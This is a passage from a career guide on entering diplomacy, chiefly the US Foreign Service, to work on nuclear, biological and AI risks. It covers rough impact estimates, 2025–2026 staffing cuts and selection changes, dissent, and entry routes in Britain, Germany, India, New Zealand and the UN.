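| Technical specialist in a foreign ministry | 0.4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 in 125 |

The diplomat from a major power competes with many able colleagues and shares each decision with several agencies, so *p* and *d* are both low. The small-state diplomat is unlikely to chair an important conference and would do so only briefly. But a chair usually has an active negotiation to run, and *d* is larger because regional groups share these posts. The specialist can apply directly for a relevant job and stay in it.

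The results are not directly comparable because the outcomes differ in value. The specialist's good outcome might be a better rule for reporting laboratory accidents, while the officer's might be a limit on Russian and American warheads. With these numbers, the two careers would do equal good if the officer's outcome were about 13 times as valuable as the specialist's, which is quite possible.

The estimates are also very uncertain. If each of the four guesses in the first example could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anything from 1 in 4 to 1 in 25,000. Independent errors partly cancel out, so a more typical range is 1 in 35 to 1 in 2,800. This range is too wide to settle whether diplomacy is better than some other good career, but it does rule out the common views that a diplomat is almost sure to make a difference and that no diplomat ever could.

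### The odds of reaching a relevant post

The United States has roughly 200 ambassadorships and more than 8,000 generalist officers, according to 80,000 Hours. If career officers held all the posts, about 2.5 per cent of them would be ambassadors on any given day. This is different from an officer's chance of becoming an ambassador during their career, because ambassadors leave after about three years and many more officers become ambassadors over that longer period.

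A better estimate compares the number of new ambassadors each year with the number of new officers. In past administrations, career diplomats would have held about 134 of 192 ambassadorships, according to the online journal American Diplomacy (2026). If each posting lasts three years, about 45 of these open every year. Some people serve more than once, so if the average is one and a half postings each, about 30 career diplomats become ambassadors for the first time each year. AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) puts normal retirements at under 5 per cent of the Foreign Service a year. If 5 per cent of 8,000 officers leave each year, the service needs about 400 new ones. That makes 30 new ambassadors for every 400 new officers, which is 7.5 per cent, or about 1 in 13.

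The odds would be far worse if current practice continued. American Diplomacy calculated that, at the rate of President Trump's first 67 nominations, career diplomats would end up with 12 of the 192 posts. By the same arithmetic, a new officer's chance would be about 1 in 150. But someone who joins in 2027 is unlikely to be a candidate before the mid-2040s, so their odds depend on how later presidents choose ambassadors, which nobody can know now.

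An ambassadorship is a poor stand-in for a relevant post. Most embassies have little to do with weapons, and Andy Weber was only a 33-year-old first secretary when he heard about the uranium in Kazakhstan. Suppose instead that 100 posts of all ranks offer a real chance to affect catastrophic risks. That makes 100 years of relevant work each year. If 400 new officers join each year, the average officer gets three months of it over a career. The first example assumed a 20 per cent chance of eight years, or 1.6 years on average, which is more than six times as much. That might be realistic for someone who is good at the job and bids only for relevant posts, but not for a typical recruit.

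### Who would have had the job

In October 2025 the State Department announced that it had 5,751 applicants, compared with 1,517 under the previous administration. AFSA (2025) called the comparison misleading. Even with 1,517 applicants, there would be nearly four for each of 400 places, so anyone who turns down an offer is easy to replace.

However, the replacement who matters for *d* is the person who would otherwise hold the weapons post 15 years later. That person would have passed several rounds of promotion and would probably be competent, which suggests *d* is small. It could be larger where few officers want the work or understand the science.

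The embassy research provides a rough check on the first example. Malis and Thrall found that having the right attaché raised the chance of an agreement in a field by about one percentage point per half-year during re-election campaigns. In the example, having this diplomat instead of the likely replacement raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points per half-year. This assumes that the choice of person matters about a tenth as much as having a specialist at all, which seems reasonable, though the attaché study mostly covered ordinary agreements.

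The formula doesn't count the good that the officer who loses the post may do in their next one, so the total benefit is slightly larger than the estimate. It also doesn't count the other work the new diplomat gives up, and for someone with rare technical skills that loss could be larger than the gain from the displaced officer's work.

### Whether there is time

80,000 Hours acknowledges that rising high enough to influence policy can take decades. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. If he is right, someone who is now a student will have no influence over that danger as a diplomat, since the entry process alone might take half of those three years.

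Many other researchers expect slower change, so it helps to see how much the answer depends on the forecast. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that it becomes too late to act, because governments and companies have made the decisions that matter or because the catastrophe has happened. The table shows the chance that a person reaches a relevant post in time.

| Chance that the window closes in any year | Still open after 3 years | Still open after 15 years |
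|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% | 21% |
| 30% | 34% | 0.5% |

The top row is a reasonable guess for nuclear weapons, which have been a danger for 80 years and will probably still be one in the 2040s. A student who wants to work on them loses little by starting in a junior post. The bottom row is close to Christiano's view of AI, which implies that only people who can reach a relevant post almost immediately have much reason to try.

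Students who worry mainly about AI should therefore be wary of joining a foreign service to work on it. They would probably do better to learn the subject in a laboratory, a regulator or a legislator's office, and move into diplomacy later if a post opens up. This doesn't apply to students who would be glad to spend a career on nuclear weapons or great-power relations if they turned out not to be the right people for AI work, since an officer in Beijing or Moscow can do useful work on either.

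Mid-career experts are in a better position, because governments can hire them as advisers or civil servants for a particular negotiation. The State Department has also begun a pilot programme to hire diplomats at mid-career (Heckman, 2026, *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs*). But experience doesn't guarantee a place, since the people the department laid off in 2025 have had little success in the hiring process.

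### What the American losses change

AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) estimates that the Senior Foreign Service, whose members rank roughly with generals and admirals, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to about 725 in October 2026. In July 2025 the State Department gave layoff notices to about 1,350 civil and foreign service employees. The people dismissed included experts on chemical and biological weapons, according to AFSA. Ten months after the notices, members of Congress wrote in a letter that the rationale "remains unclear" (Rep. Bera's office, 2026).

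Many others retired because they could not find another post. A returning ambassador has 90 days to find another assignment or retire. Nearly a dozen former officials told CNN that the administration had no senior posts for career diplomats (Hansler, *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out*). The administration had also recalled at least two dozen career ambassadors in December 2025.

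Tommy Pigott, the department's spokesman, told CNN that the claim of a hollowed-out service was "false", that the cuts had removed redundant positions, and that diplomats could now respond faster. He said that experienced officers were running the embassies without an ambassador. This is true, but Malis's work on disputes suggests that a stand-in does less well than an ambassador. Vacancies have fallen since May, when 115 of 195 posts were empty. *America's Diplomats* (The Steady State and Cekuta, 2026) puts the number at 93 of 196 on 27 October.

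AFSA's staff surveys support the critics, but the people who replied may not represent the whole Foreign Service. In 2026, 89 per cent of respondents said that policy changes had undermined their ability to advance American priorities. According to AFSA's *Nearly 90% of U.S. Diplomats Surveyed Say Trump Administration Changes Have Undermined*, 1,061 of the 6,400 members surveyed replied, or 17 per cent. A year earlier, 2,102 of 6,484 had replied, or 32 per cent. About 85 per cent of the Foreign Service belongs to AFSA, its president told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, so surveying only members causes little bias. A bigger source of bias is that unhappy people are more likely to answer a survey from their union, especially while the union is fighting the administration over its bargaining rights. Fear may also have kept some critics from replying, and the survey misses people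 who had already left.

Even if every member who didn't reply in 2026 disagreed with the 89 per cent, about 15 per cent of members would still hold that view. The same calculation for 2025 gives a minimum of about 28 per cent, because more people replied and 86 per cent of them gave a similar answer. The real figures are probably much higher. AFSA warns against treating the respondents as typical of the whole service or reading too much into changes between the two years.

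More encouragingly for a potential recruit, 64 per cent of respondents in 2026 said they would choose the Foreign Service again, about the same as the year before. The share in the whole service may be higher if the respondents are unhappier than their colleagues.

These losses could make a new diplomat either more or less useful. The argument for more useful is that experienced people are now scarce, which raises *d*. An office that had five specialists in biological weapons and now has one will gain a lot from a second, and the likely replacement for any senior post is weaker than before.

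But a shortage of diplomats makes each one more valuable only if the government wants their work. The administration has cut senior posts and given its most important negotiations to outsiders, which lowers both *p* and *q*. New officers also have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, in what one dismissed diplomat described to CNN as "an apprenticeship profession". They have less time to learn, too, since 72 per cent of respondents in 2026 reported heavier workloads because of staff shortages, up from 61 per cent.

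If the losses double *d* in the first example but halve *p* and *q*, the result falls by half, to about 1 in 620. If a later administration restores the posts and starts using its diplomats again while experts are still scarce, the result rises to about 1 in 160. The value of joining the American service now therefore depends largely on whether a future government rebuilds it.

Officers already in the middle ranks are best placed to benefit from the staffing gap in the US Foreign Service, because they could fill senior posts within a few years. The gap will probably have closed by the time a new recruit is ready, and it could close sooner if Congress helps dismissed staff to return, as the American Foreign Service Association wants. Other countries' diplomats don't face these problems, and 80,000 Hours thinks that people in smaller services may rise faster and gain more influence.

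### When the policy is wrong

The estimate so far assumes that the diplomat always works to reduce risk. But diplomats carry out their government's policy, which sometimes raises the risk. For example, an unusually able American diplomat in Geneva in November 2026 would have used that skill to resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

If a government is right in three openings out of four, and the diplomat's skill helps its policy equally whether it is right or wrong, the harm done in one quarter of the openings cancels out the benefit from another quarter. The net benefit is then half of what the formula gives. If the government is right only half the time, the net benefit is zero, however skilled the diplomat is.

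Diplomats can improve on this by asking for posts where they agree with the policy. They can also work hard on the instructions they think are right and do only what the job requires on the rest. But officers don't always get to choose their posts, and AFSA listed "directed assignments" among the changes that members found controversial in 2025. Doing the minimum is hard to tell apart from quietly sabotaging an elected government.

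Diplomats who disagree with a policy can object openly. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the State Department created a Dissent Channel, which let staff send disagreements directly to senior officials and promised them a reply. In July 2021, about two dozen people at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. It fell a month later. Dissenters' advice can also increase risk. In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to call for military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. The strikes might have led to a clash between nuclear powers, because Russian forces were fighting alongside that government.

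Dissent has become riskier for American diplomats. Their annual evaluations now include a rating for "fidelity" to the administration's policies, which 77 per cent of respondents to the 2025 survey called a major or moderate concern. Pigott told CNN that the new reviews measured performance properly and that reform was long overdue. The administration has also limited the power of the board that hears appeals against removals, arguing that the secretary of state has the final say (Heckman, 2026, *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*). AFSA still gives awards for constructive dissent, but diplomats now have to consider whether an objection could end their careers.

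Some respondents to the 2026 survey described pressure to make their reports fit Washington's political views, and said that unwelcome news went unreported. These accounts are anonymous, and AFSA doesn't say how common the pressure is. But a president who hears only agreeable reports about a nuclear rival is more likely to misjudge it, and an officer who cannot report honestly has lost one of the few ways junior staff can influence policy.

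A serious argument against diplomats pursuing their own policy goals is that voters elect the president, not career officials. Just Security, a legal and policy website, describes how Trump and his advisers came to believe that career officials were running their own foreign policy instead of serving the president. Someone who joins a foreign service to reduce AI risk, whatever the government wants, is close to what those advisers feared. Such a person should expect to lose most arguments and to carry out the government's decisions anyway.

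Diplomats can also become too sympathetic to the country where they serve, a tendency that American officials call "clientitis". After years of living in a country, speaking its language and depending on its officials, diplomats may find its government's excuses reasonable and play down a violation that their own government needs to know about. Some sympathy is useful, though, since negotiators can find acceptable terms only if they understand what the other side fears. Foreign services deal with the problem mainly by moving diplomats to new posts every few years, but they lose expertise as a result.

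Resignation is the last resort. Three American diplomats resigned in early 2003 over the coming invasion of Iraq, and the war went ahead. A resignation draws attention for a few days and sets *n* to zero, and the post goes to someone who is probably more willing to carry out the policy. It is sometimes still right, because people should not do work they believe is seriously wrong. In the 2026 survey, 58 per cent of those who answered a question about why they might leave early cited "moral conflicts about my work", though some of them were committed to staying. It helps to join with some savings and another career in mind, so that leaving is a real option.

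### Think tanks and domestic policy

An analyst at a think tank can choose a subject, start work on it at once and publish a disagreement with the government. This avoids much of the trouble over timing and direction. But the analyst has no authority to offer anything to another country, and influences policy only if an official reads and uses the work. 80,000 Hours also points out that even junior diplomats get substantive work, which new think tank staff often do not.

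Domestic policy looks like a stronger option than diplomacy for AI in particular. A legislator's aide can help write a law on testing or incident reporting without a rival government's consent, and can reach a useful position within a few years. The same person could do much less about nuclear weapons, where the danger depends largely on what other governments do. People can also move between these jobs. A few years in a foreign ministry would help an analyst judge what another government might accept, and someone who has helped write an AI law would know more than most diplomats about what their own country could promise.

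## Posts, skills and entry routes

Diplomats negotiate most multilateral weapons agreements in Geneva, Vienna, New York and The Hague. It is easy to find out where a particular danger is discussed but harder to get a post there, and the route depends heavily on nationality.

### Where the posts are

| Post | Main subjects | What a junior person does |
|---|---|---|
| Mission in Geneva | Biological weapons, autonomous weapons | Takes notes, checks each new draft against the instructions, attends small groups when the ambassador is elsewhere |
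| Mission in Vienna | Nuclear inspections, nuclear testing | Reads inspectors' reports before board meetings, finds out how other members will vote |
| Mission in New York | UN resolutions, NPT conferences, UN talks on AI | Follows dozens of draft resolutions each October, collects co-sponsors, drafts explanations of votes |
| Embassy in The Hague | Chemical weapons | Follows inspections and budgets at the chemical weapons agency, reports on its council |
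| Arms control or technology office in a capital | Any of these, plus export controls | Drafts instructions and gets other ministries to accept them |
| Science attaché's office in an embassy | Research, health, computing | Visits laboratories and companies, reports on what they are doing, sets up joint projects |

A junior diplomat's work depends as much on the size of their country as on the city where they are posted. A large delegation includes lawyers, military officers and scientists, so its newest member may spend months on one article of a draft. A small mission in Geneva may have three diplomats to cover disarmament, trade, health and human rights. Its junior member may speak for the country within weeks, sometimes after first reading the text the night before.

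Some governments also have technology ambassadors, who deal with companies as well as other governments. Denmark sent the first one to Silicon Valley in 2017. Junior staff in such an office prepare meetings with companies and tell their government what the companies are building. This could be useful work on AI, since companies usually know about a dangerous incident long before any government does.

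International organisations offer a different kind of work. A junior officer in the UN disarmament office prepares documents, speaker lists and procedural notes for whoever chairs a meeting. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material and check seals and cameras, and the chemical weapons agency's inspectors do similar work at chemical plants. Both agencies usually hire people with several years of technical experience, and most of their staff have to leave after about seven years. The EU's diplomatic service takes roughly a third of its diplomats from member states' foreign ministries, so joining a ministry is a common way in. The European Commission's AI Office hires technical experts directly, but they mostly enforce EU law.

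### The merger of the American bureaus

Until 2025 the US State Department had one bureau for nonproliferation and another for arms control and verification. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would combine them under one assistant secretary, as part of a plan to cut the department's offices from 734 to 602 (Kimball 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). The plan also included a separate bureau for emerging threats. The merged bureau is now called the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

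Rubio blamed a "bloated bureaucracy that stifles innovation". There is a reasonable case for joining arms control and nonproliferation, because the NPT covers both and the same experts often work on both. Earlier administrations had also rearranged the offices. The Clinton administration moved an independent arms control agency into the State Department in 1999. The George W. Bush administration merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005, and the Obama administration moved some of the work out again in 2010.

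Current and former officials told Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, that the new merger would probably weaken the government's work on weapons. The undersecretary in charge would oversee five bureaus, up from three, and would have one fewer senior official to help with arms control. In 2010 Senator Richard Lugar opposed combining arms control and verification. The usual worry about combining them is that officials who want an agreement to survive may be too slow to say the other side is cheating.

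It will be hard to tell how much harm the merger itself did, because the department also lost many of its experts at about the same time. For a new officer, the main effects are fewer senior jobs to aim for and perhaps slightly easier moves between nuclear, chemical and biological work.

### Skills, and the evidence for them

In 2022 the State Department looked for 13 qualities in new officers, including judgement, composure, clear writing and the ability to draw conclusions from data. Examiners chose them by analysing the job and surveying people about it, according to Delahanty (2022). The department now uses a list of 11, according to *A New Chapter of American Statecraft* (Landau 2026). Such a list is a careful summary of what diplomats think their work requires, but for most of these qualities, nobody has good evidence on whether people with more of them get better agreements.

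Specialist knowledge is the skill best supported by evidence, which comes from Malis and Thrall's results on attachés. The American envoys' mistakes about Iran's reactor in February 2026 also suggest that it matters. A diplomat needs to know enough to ask an expert what a proposal would still allow, which doesn't take a doctorate. For example, if a draft covers all "high-containment" laboratories, a delegate should ask how much dangerous work happens in ordinary ones.

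Some experimental evidence also supports listening, or at least thinking hard about what the other side wants. In 2008 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues had business students negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so they could reach a deal only by finding something else to trade. About three-quarters of the pairs reached a deal when one negotiator was told to consider what the other was thinking, compared with about four in ten pairs without that instruction. Asking negotiators to imagine the other side's feelings helped less. The students had no government to answer to, so the effect in real talks could be much smaller.

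The argument that drafting skill matters relies mostly on examples, such as the phrase instructing the INF delegation to listen to the Soviets and the paragraph that Reto Wollenmann wrote on his phone in Geneva. People remember these because they worked, and forget the many clever phrases that other delegations refused. Still, junior diplomats write so much that someone who dislikes writing will probably be unhappy in the job.

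Languages matter less for entry than many applicants expect. The US Foreign Service requires none and teaches officers the ones they need. In weapons talks at the UN, most informal bargaining happens in English, though French is useful in Geneva. For someone who wants to work on relations between the great powers, Russian or Chinese is probably worth years of study, because that work depends on understanding people outside the meeting room.

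We have only practitioners' advice to suggest that building support across agencies and being patient matter, but that advice is consistent. Andy Weber, who found the uranium in Kazakhstan, told 80,000 Hours that his work on biological threats depended on close relations with other agencies, including the head of the Centers for Disease Control. The review adds that many procedures "will feel tedious and irrational". Nitze's experience supports the advice about agencies, since he produced a serious proposal without their help and then could not get them to back it.

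### What AI tools already do

Diplomats already use AI for a good deal of routine writing and research. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, an account by the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal body that helped pay for the project, puts the department's output at 6,300 cables a day in 2023. The department's chat tool has since reached 62,000 employees, who reported saving an average of two hours a week on tasks such as research and drafting.

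The two-hour average may cover only the people who use the tool most or who answered a survey. If all 62,000 people saved two hours a week, they would save 124,000 hours in total, but the fund's own total for the most common uses is 20,000.

Individual officers have gone further. Paul Kruchoski, a former State Department manager, describes one who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a speech, summarise cables and draft recommendations. The work took an afternoon instead of several days. At a six-hour event, teams of diplomats built chatbots for practising negotiation and a tool that briefs officers before they move to a new post. Kruchoski says diplomats are not using these tools for high-stakes work. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* also lists speechwriting, sorting emails to consulates and analysing video of Security Council debates as current uses.

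Diplomats could also use AI agents to follow six UN committees at once and report which delegations had changed their wording overnight, but they mostly don't yet, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*. This would help small missions most, because they cannot send a person to every meeting.

New diplomats may miss out on some training, though, because many of them learn what other governments care about by writing summaries and comparing drafts. As AI takes over more of this work, junior officers will be more useful for noticing when a summary is wrong and for hearing things in the corridor that no delegation would put in writing. Officers who have never written a report from scratch may find it harder to spot the errors.

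### Joining the US Foreign Service

Older application guides may be out of date because the State Department has changed nearly every stage of selection since 2025. The process below is current as of December 2026.

1. The candidate registers for the entrance test and chooses one of five career tracks. The political track leads most naturally to work on weapons, and the economic track to work on technology and trade. According to the State Department's careers site, candidates must be US citizens, at least 20 and under 60, and willing to serve anywhere. They don't need a degree.
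2. They take the Foreign Service Officer Test, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, English grammar, American history and foreign policy, and logical reasoning. The department planned to hold it quarterly in 2026, with registration opening a month before each date.
3. Candidates who pass take a written examination. It replaced a panel that used to read each candidate's file.
4. They take an oral examination on American foreign policy, diplomatic history and negotiation.
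5. Those who pass go through medical and security checks, and then a final panel reviews their suitability.
6. The department places successful candidates on a ranked list and makes offers from the top as it needs people.
7. New officers begin with an orientation course known as A-100.

The State Department first used the revised Foreign Service Officer Test on 18–25 October 2025. In *Register for the Foreign Service Officer Test (FSOT) by October 16!*, Rennick told students at Central Washington University that the department had dropped the personal essays and the questions on judgement in workplace situations, and had added a section on logic. In that section, candidates have to find assumptions and flaws in an argument, according to FEDmanager's *State Department Launches New Foreign Service Officer Test; Retakes Required*.

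On 1 April 2026 the State Department announced new written and oral examinations and a revised orientation course, and scheduled the next test for 15–22 May (Lokmat Times' *US revamps Foreign Service selection, training* (2026)). In 2023 the assessment day consisted of a written case exercise, a group exercise and an interview (the State Department's *FSO Test Information and Selection Process* (2023)). The department now describes the assessment as having a written and an oral part, so the new written examination appears to be the first half of the assessment.

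On its page *How can I prepare for the Foreign Service Officer Test (FSOT)?*, the department told candidates in 2023 to expect at least 18 months between the test and the ranked list. Dropping the file review may have shortened that by some weeks. Candidates have traditionally stayed on the list for up to 18 months, so someone could wait three years and never get an offer.

In September 2025 the department told everyone on the list to take the revised test or lose their eligibility. AFSA (2025) objected that these people had already met every requirement. About 99 new staff were due to start on 22 September, a little over ten weeks after the department laid off hundreds of officers, according to Defense One's *Shortly after laying off hundreds, State hires new class of foreign service* (2025).

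The retake rule also makes the applicant figures harder to interpret. The department said the October 2025 total of over 5,700 was its highest in a decade for a single test date (Talcott (2025), in *State reports boost in foreign service applications*). Some of these applicants had probably already passed and had to apply again. AFSA replied that 6,514 people had applied in 2021, but that figure covers a whole year. The average of 18,400 people a year who took the test under President Obama is a more useful comparison.

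### Whether the new selection is better

The department's main argument for the written examination is that officers must think critically and "write clear prose", as CBS News' *State Department overhauls Foreign Service Officer Test* reported. This is a good argument, because so much of the job is writing. An examination also sets every candidate the same task, whereas a file favours people who have already had interesting jobs.

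But the file review seemed to save the examiners a lot of work. Delahanty reports that between 1980 and 2006 about 24 per cent of candidates passed the written test, and about a quarter of those then passed the assessment. After the department added the file review in 2007, nearly 60 per cent of the people assessed passed. At those rates, finding 100 people who pass takes about 400 assessments without the review and about 170 with it.

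This is weaker evidence for the review than it looks, because the file readers scored the files on the same 13 qualities that the assessment measured. Their success shows that examiners could predict each other's judgements, but doesn't show that the people they chose became better diplomats.

A second piece of evidence is partly circular. In 2021 the examiners identified 1,007 people who had passed the test but would have been rejected by a computer program trained on earlier reviewers' scores. Only 11 of them reached the assessment, and four passed it. But all 1,007 still had to get past the same program, so it's not surprising that few did.

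Critics thought the review was unfair. In The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the former officer Simon Hankinson argues that the department used it to favour applicants from certain racial groups who had lower test scores. He presents this as his belief about the department's motives and gives no hiring figures. Delahanty says reviewers saw a number instead of each candidate's name, but also that relying more on files would probably have brought in more women and minority candidates. Hankinson and Delahanty therefore disagree less about who would benefit than about whether those people were the best candidates.

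The change may put applicants with scientific training at a disadvantage, because reviewers used to give credit for work experience and applicants are now tested on American history and grammar instead. An engineer gets little or no credit for being able to explain how a centrifuge works before the oral examination.

The orientation course is also disputed. The department has added lectures on "America First" foreign policy, readings from George Washington, George Kennan and Samuel Huntington, and training in negotiation and public speaking. It has removed exercises such as one in which blindfolded recruits threw objects into a bucket. In *State Department Reform Plan Raises More Questions Than Answers* (2026), AFSA welcomed the return of recruitment but said that history and negotiation had always been part of the course, and worried that ideology would now shape it. The final suitability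 panel may matter more than the course, because it also considers a candidate's "cohesion with Foreign Service mission". That phrase is vague, so its effect on selection could be small or large.

*Rubio Orders State Department Overhaul in Foreign Service* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department downgraded about 200 senior overseas posts so that less senior officers could compete for them. Its spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said this would reward performance over years of service, and accepted that there might be fewer promotions at some levels. If the department carries this out fairly, a talented officer could reach an important post sooner, which would support the fourth premise. That officer might then have fewer senior ranks to rise to.

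### Fellowships, mid-career entry and other American jobs

On 22 October 2026 the State Department announced that it was renewing the Pickering, Rangel and Payne fellowships, which pay for a graduate degree in return for service as a diplomat. According to Landau, fellows will receive up to $55,000 a year for tuition and $33,000 for living expenses, compared with $24,000 and $18,000 before. That is up to $176,000 over a two-year degree, about twice the old total. Fellows must study at an approved programme in the Washington area, and the first groups will be small. Candidates now have to pass the entrance test and the written examination before they can get a place, so it makes sense for students to take the test first and plan the degree around the result.

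Experienced people can apply through the Lateral Entry Pilot Program, though they still have to pass the officers' assessment. Congress ordered this five-year trial, which began in 2024 with up to 35 places in cyberspace, climate and global health security (The Foreign Service Journal, 2024). Recruits start at the middle ranks (Federal News Network, *State Dept seeks mid-career experts to join Foreign Service*), and the State Department sends them first to a post that fits their expertise.

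In the round it announced in October 2026, the department asks for expertise in foreign aid. The union, AFSA, pointed out in *State Department’s Lateral Entry Recruitment Program Exposes the Absurdity and Waste* that the administration had just fired 2,000 people with that expertise, who would now have to pass an entrance exam to return. The union also opposes lateral entry in general, because it thinks officers should earn senior work through a series of postings. That objection is weaker for subjects such as AI, where few officers could have gained the knowledge inside the service. Newhouse (2026) reports in *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* that a bill introduced in July 2026 would let officers whom the administration forced out return without retaking the test.

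State Department civil service jobs would suit many specialists better, but few are currently open to outsiders. For example, a June 2026 vacancy for work with technical international agencies was open only to existing staff and to federal employees who had lost their jobs (State Department, *Foreign Affairs Officer Job in Washington, DC*). The department is also looking for more positions to reclassify as "at-will", which would make it easier to dismiss the people in them (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*).

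Political appointments are the fastest route to influence but the hardest to plan for. 80,000 Hours says these posts generally require seniority and a personal relationship with the president's team, although junior campaign workers sometimes get them. An expert who advised a winning presidential campaign could hold a senior arms control post within a year, but could lose it four years later.

### Britain, Germany, India and New Zealand

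British graduates usually apply to the diplomatic branch of the Civil Service Fast Stream, a training scheme that selects candidates through online tests, an assessment centre and a final interview board. The Foreign Office also advertises individual jobs at every level, so a chemist can apply directly for a post on chemical weapons. This makes Britain's diplomatic service one of the easier ones for a specialist to join mid-career, although the Foreign Office has been cutting staff. Technical people who care about AI can also join the government's AI Security Institute, whose work supports British diplomats.

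Germany recruits its senior diplomats as generalists. Candidates need German citizenship, a master's degree or equivalent, good English and usually another foreign language. Those who pass the written and oral tests spend about a year at the Foreign Office's academy in Berlin. They then change posts every three or four years, so an officer who wants to specialise in disarmament has to keep requesting posts in that field.

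India chooses diplomats through the same examination as its senior administrators and police officers. Several hundred thousand people sit the first paper each year for roughly 1,000 places, of which only a few dozen are in the Indian Foreign Service. Most candidates must be between 21 and 32 and may sit the examination up to six times, with more generous limits for disadvantaged groups. The written papers carry 1,750 marks and the interview 275, about 14 per cent of the total. Candidates with the highest marks get their first choice of service. An officer can later work in the foreign ministry's disarmament division or at India's separate disarmament mission in Geneva, but outsiders cannot apply for those jobs. For an Indian scientist over the age limit, advising the government from a laboratory or research institute is a more realistic route.

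New Zealand has no national examination of this kind. Its foreign ministry hires small groups of graduates as policy officers through applications, interviews and exercises. Recruits need citizenship and a high-level security clearance. Only a few people work on disarmament, but they are involved in a lot of it. New Zealand was one of the seven states that proposed to write a treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. A junior officer there has a good chance of working on a real proposal, though Russia is fairly unlikely to accept it.

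### The United Nations

The UN's Young Professionals Programme is open to people aged 32 or younger who have a degree and good English or French, and who come from a country with too few citizens on the UN's staff. The eligible countries and exam subjects change from year to year. Disarmament falls under political affairs, a subject the UN doesn't offer every year. People who pass the exam go on a reserve list and may never get a job. Their chances are worse than usual now because the UN cut well over 2,000 posts from its 2026 budget.

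Some governments pay for their own citizens to work at the UN for two or three years as junior professional officers. This is often a better route for people from those countries because the job is already funded.

The UN also runs a disarmament fellowship, which the General Assembly created in 1978. Governments nominate young officials, and about 25 a year visit the main negotiating bodies and learn how treaties work. People outside government can't apply, but a new diplomat in a small ministry may face little competition for the nomination. The chemical weapons agency has a programme for chemists and engineers from developing countries, which includes a placement in industry. UN bodies are short of money, so applicants should ask for the date of the next intake before planning a year around either programme.

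### Three paths

An American student of 21 who is most worried about nuclear war could take the entrance test in early 2027 and, if she does well on the written examination too, apply for a fellowship. Without one, she might reach the ranked list in late 2028 and join in 2029. New officers usually have limited control over their posts for the first four years or so, which include at least a year of consular work such as issuing visas. Her first realistic chance at an arms control job would come in about 2033, when she is 27 or 28. That is probably soon enough for work on nuclear weapons.

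Someone considering diplomacy can test their fit by watching an open UN disarmament meeting online and spending an hour writing one page on which governments changed their position and why. They can then compare the page with an independent daily account, such as Richard Guthrie's reports on the biological weapons talks. Wanting to try again the next day is a good sign, even if they missed most of what mattered. They can take the free practice version of the entrance test to find out how much history they need to learn.

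A 35-year-old engineer who designs computer chips should think carefully before joining a foreign service at entry level. He would compete with other applicants on subjects he doesn't know, then wait years before anyone needed his technical knowledge. If he is American, he could watch for a technology round of the lateral entry programme, and meanwhile look for work advising Congress or a think tank on how to verify limits on AI. If he is British, he could apply for a technical job in government straight away. A nuclear or chemical engineer could also become an international inspector.

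Engineers considering this work could test their fit over a weekend by writing two pages on how an inspector could tell whether the chips in a data centre were training a large model. They could then send the pages to an official or analyst who isn't an engineer, and ask what that person would still need to know before agreeing to a rule. Engineers who enjoy answering that question, and can bear to leave out most of what they know, would probably be good at this work.

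The third person is a 26-year-old lawyer from New Zealand who is worried about autonomous weapons. She could join the foreign ministry as a policy officer, ask for disarmament work early, and try to get the UN fellowship once she has some experience. By her mid-thirties she might be running a small drafting group in Geneva, but she shouldn't plan on chairing a conference. The main risk is that the ministry moves her to trade policy just as the talks become serious.

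A half-hour phone call with a current or former disarmament officer can help a candidate decide whether to apply. Useful questions include how many people do this work, how long they stay, where the last few to leave went next, and what the officer did the previous week. If the officer spent most of that week getting the defence ministry to approve a two-paragraph statement, and the candidate still finds the job attractive, she has good reason to apply.
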